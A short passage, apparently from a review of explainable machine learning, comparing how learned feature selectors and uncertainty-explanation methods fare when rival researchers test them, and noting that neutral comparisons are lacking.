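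Learned selectors did worse when other researchers tested them. L2X's accuracy on digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4% when REAL-X's developers scored it with a separate evaluator they had built. SUWR's developers then found that REAL-X leaked too. Among methods that explain uncertainty, the information-theoretic Shapley values of Watson and colleagues found 59% of the noise features in a simple test by Iversen and colleagues, whose own method found 85%. CLUE did no better than chance on that test, though the test was poorly suited to CLUE's purpose.

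Nearly all of these comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, so they don't establish whether grounding scores in information or uncertainty makes them better or worse. Schiller and colleagues promote no attribution method of their own, but they left out methods with other foundations. No neutral researchers appear to have put axiomatic, information-based and uncertainty-based methods through the same tests, with leakage controlled and the relevant features known.
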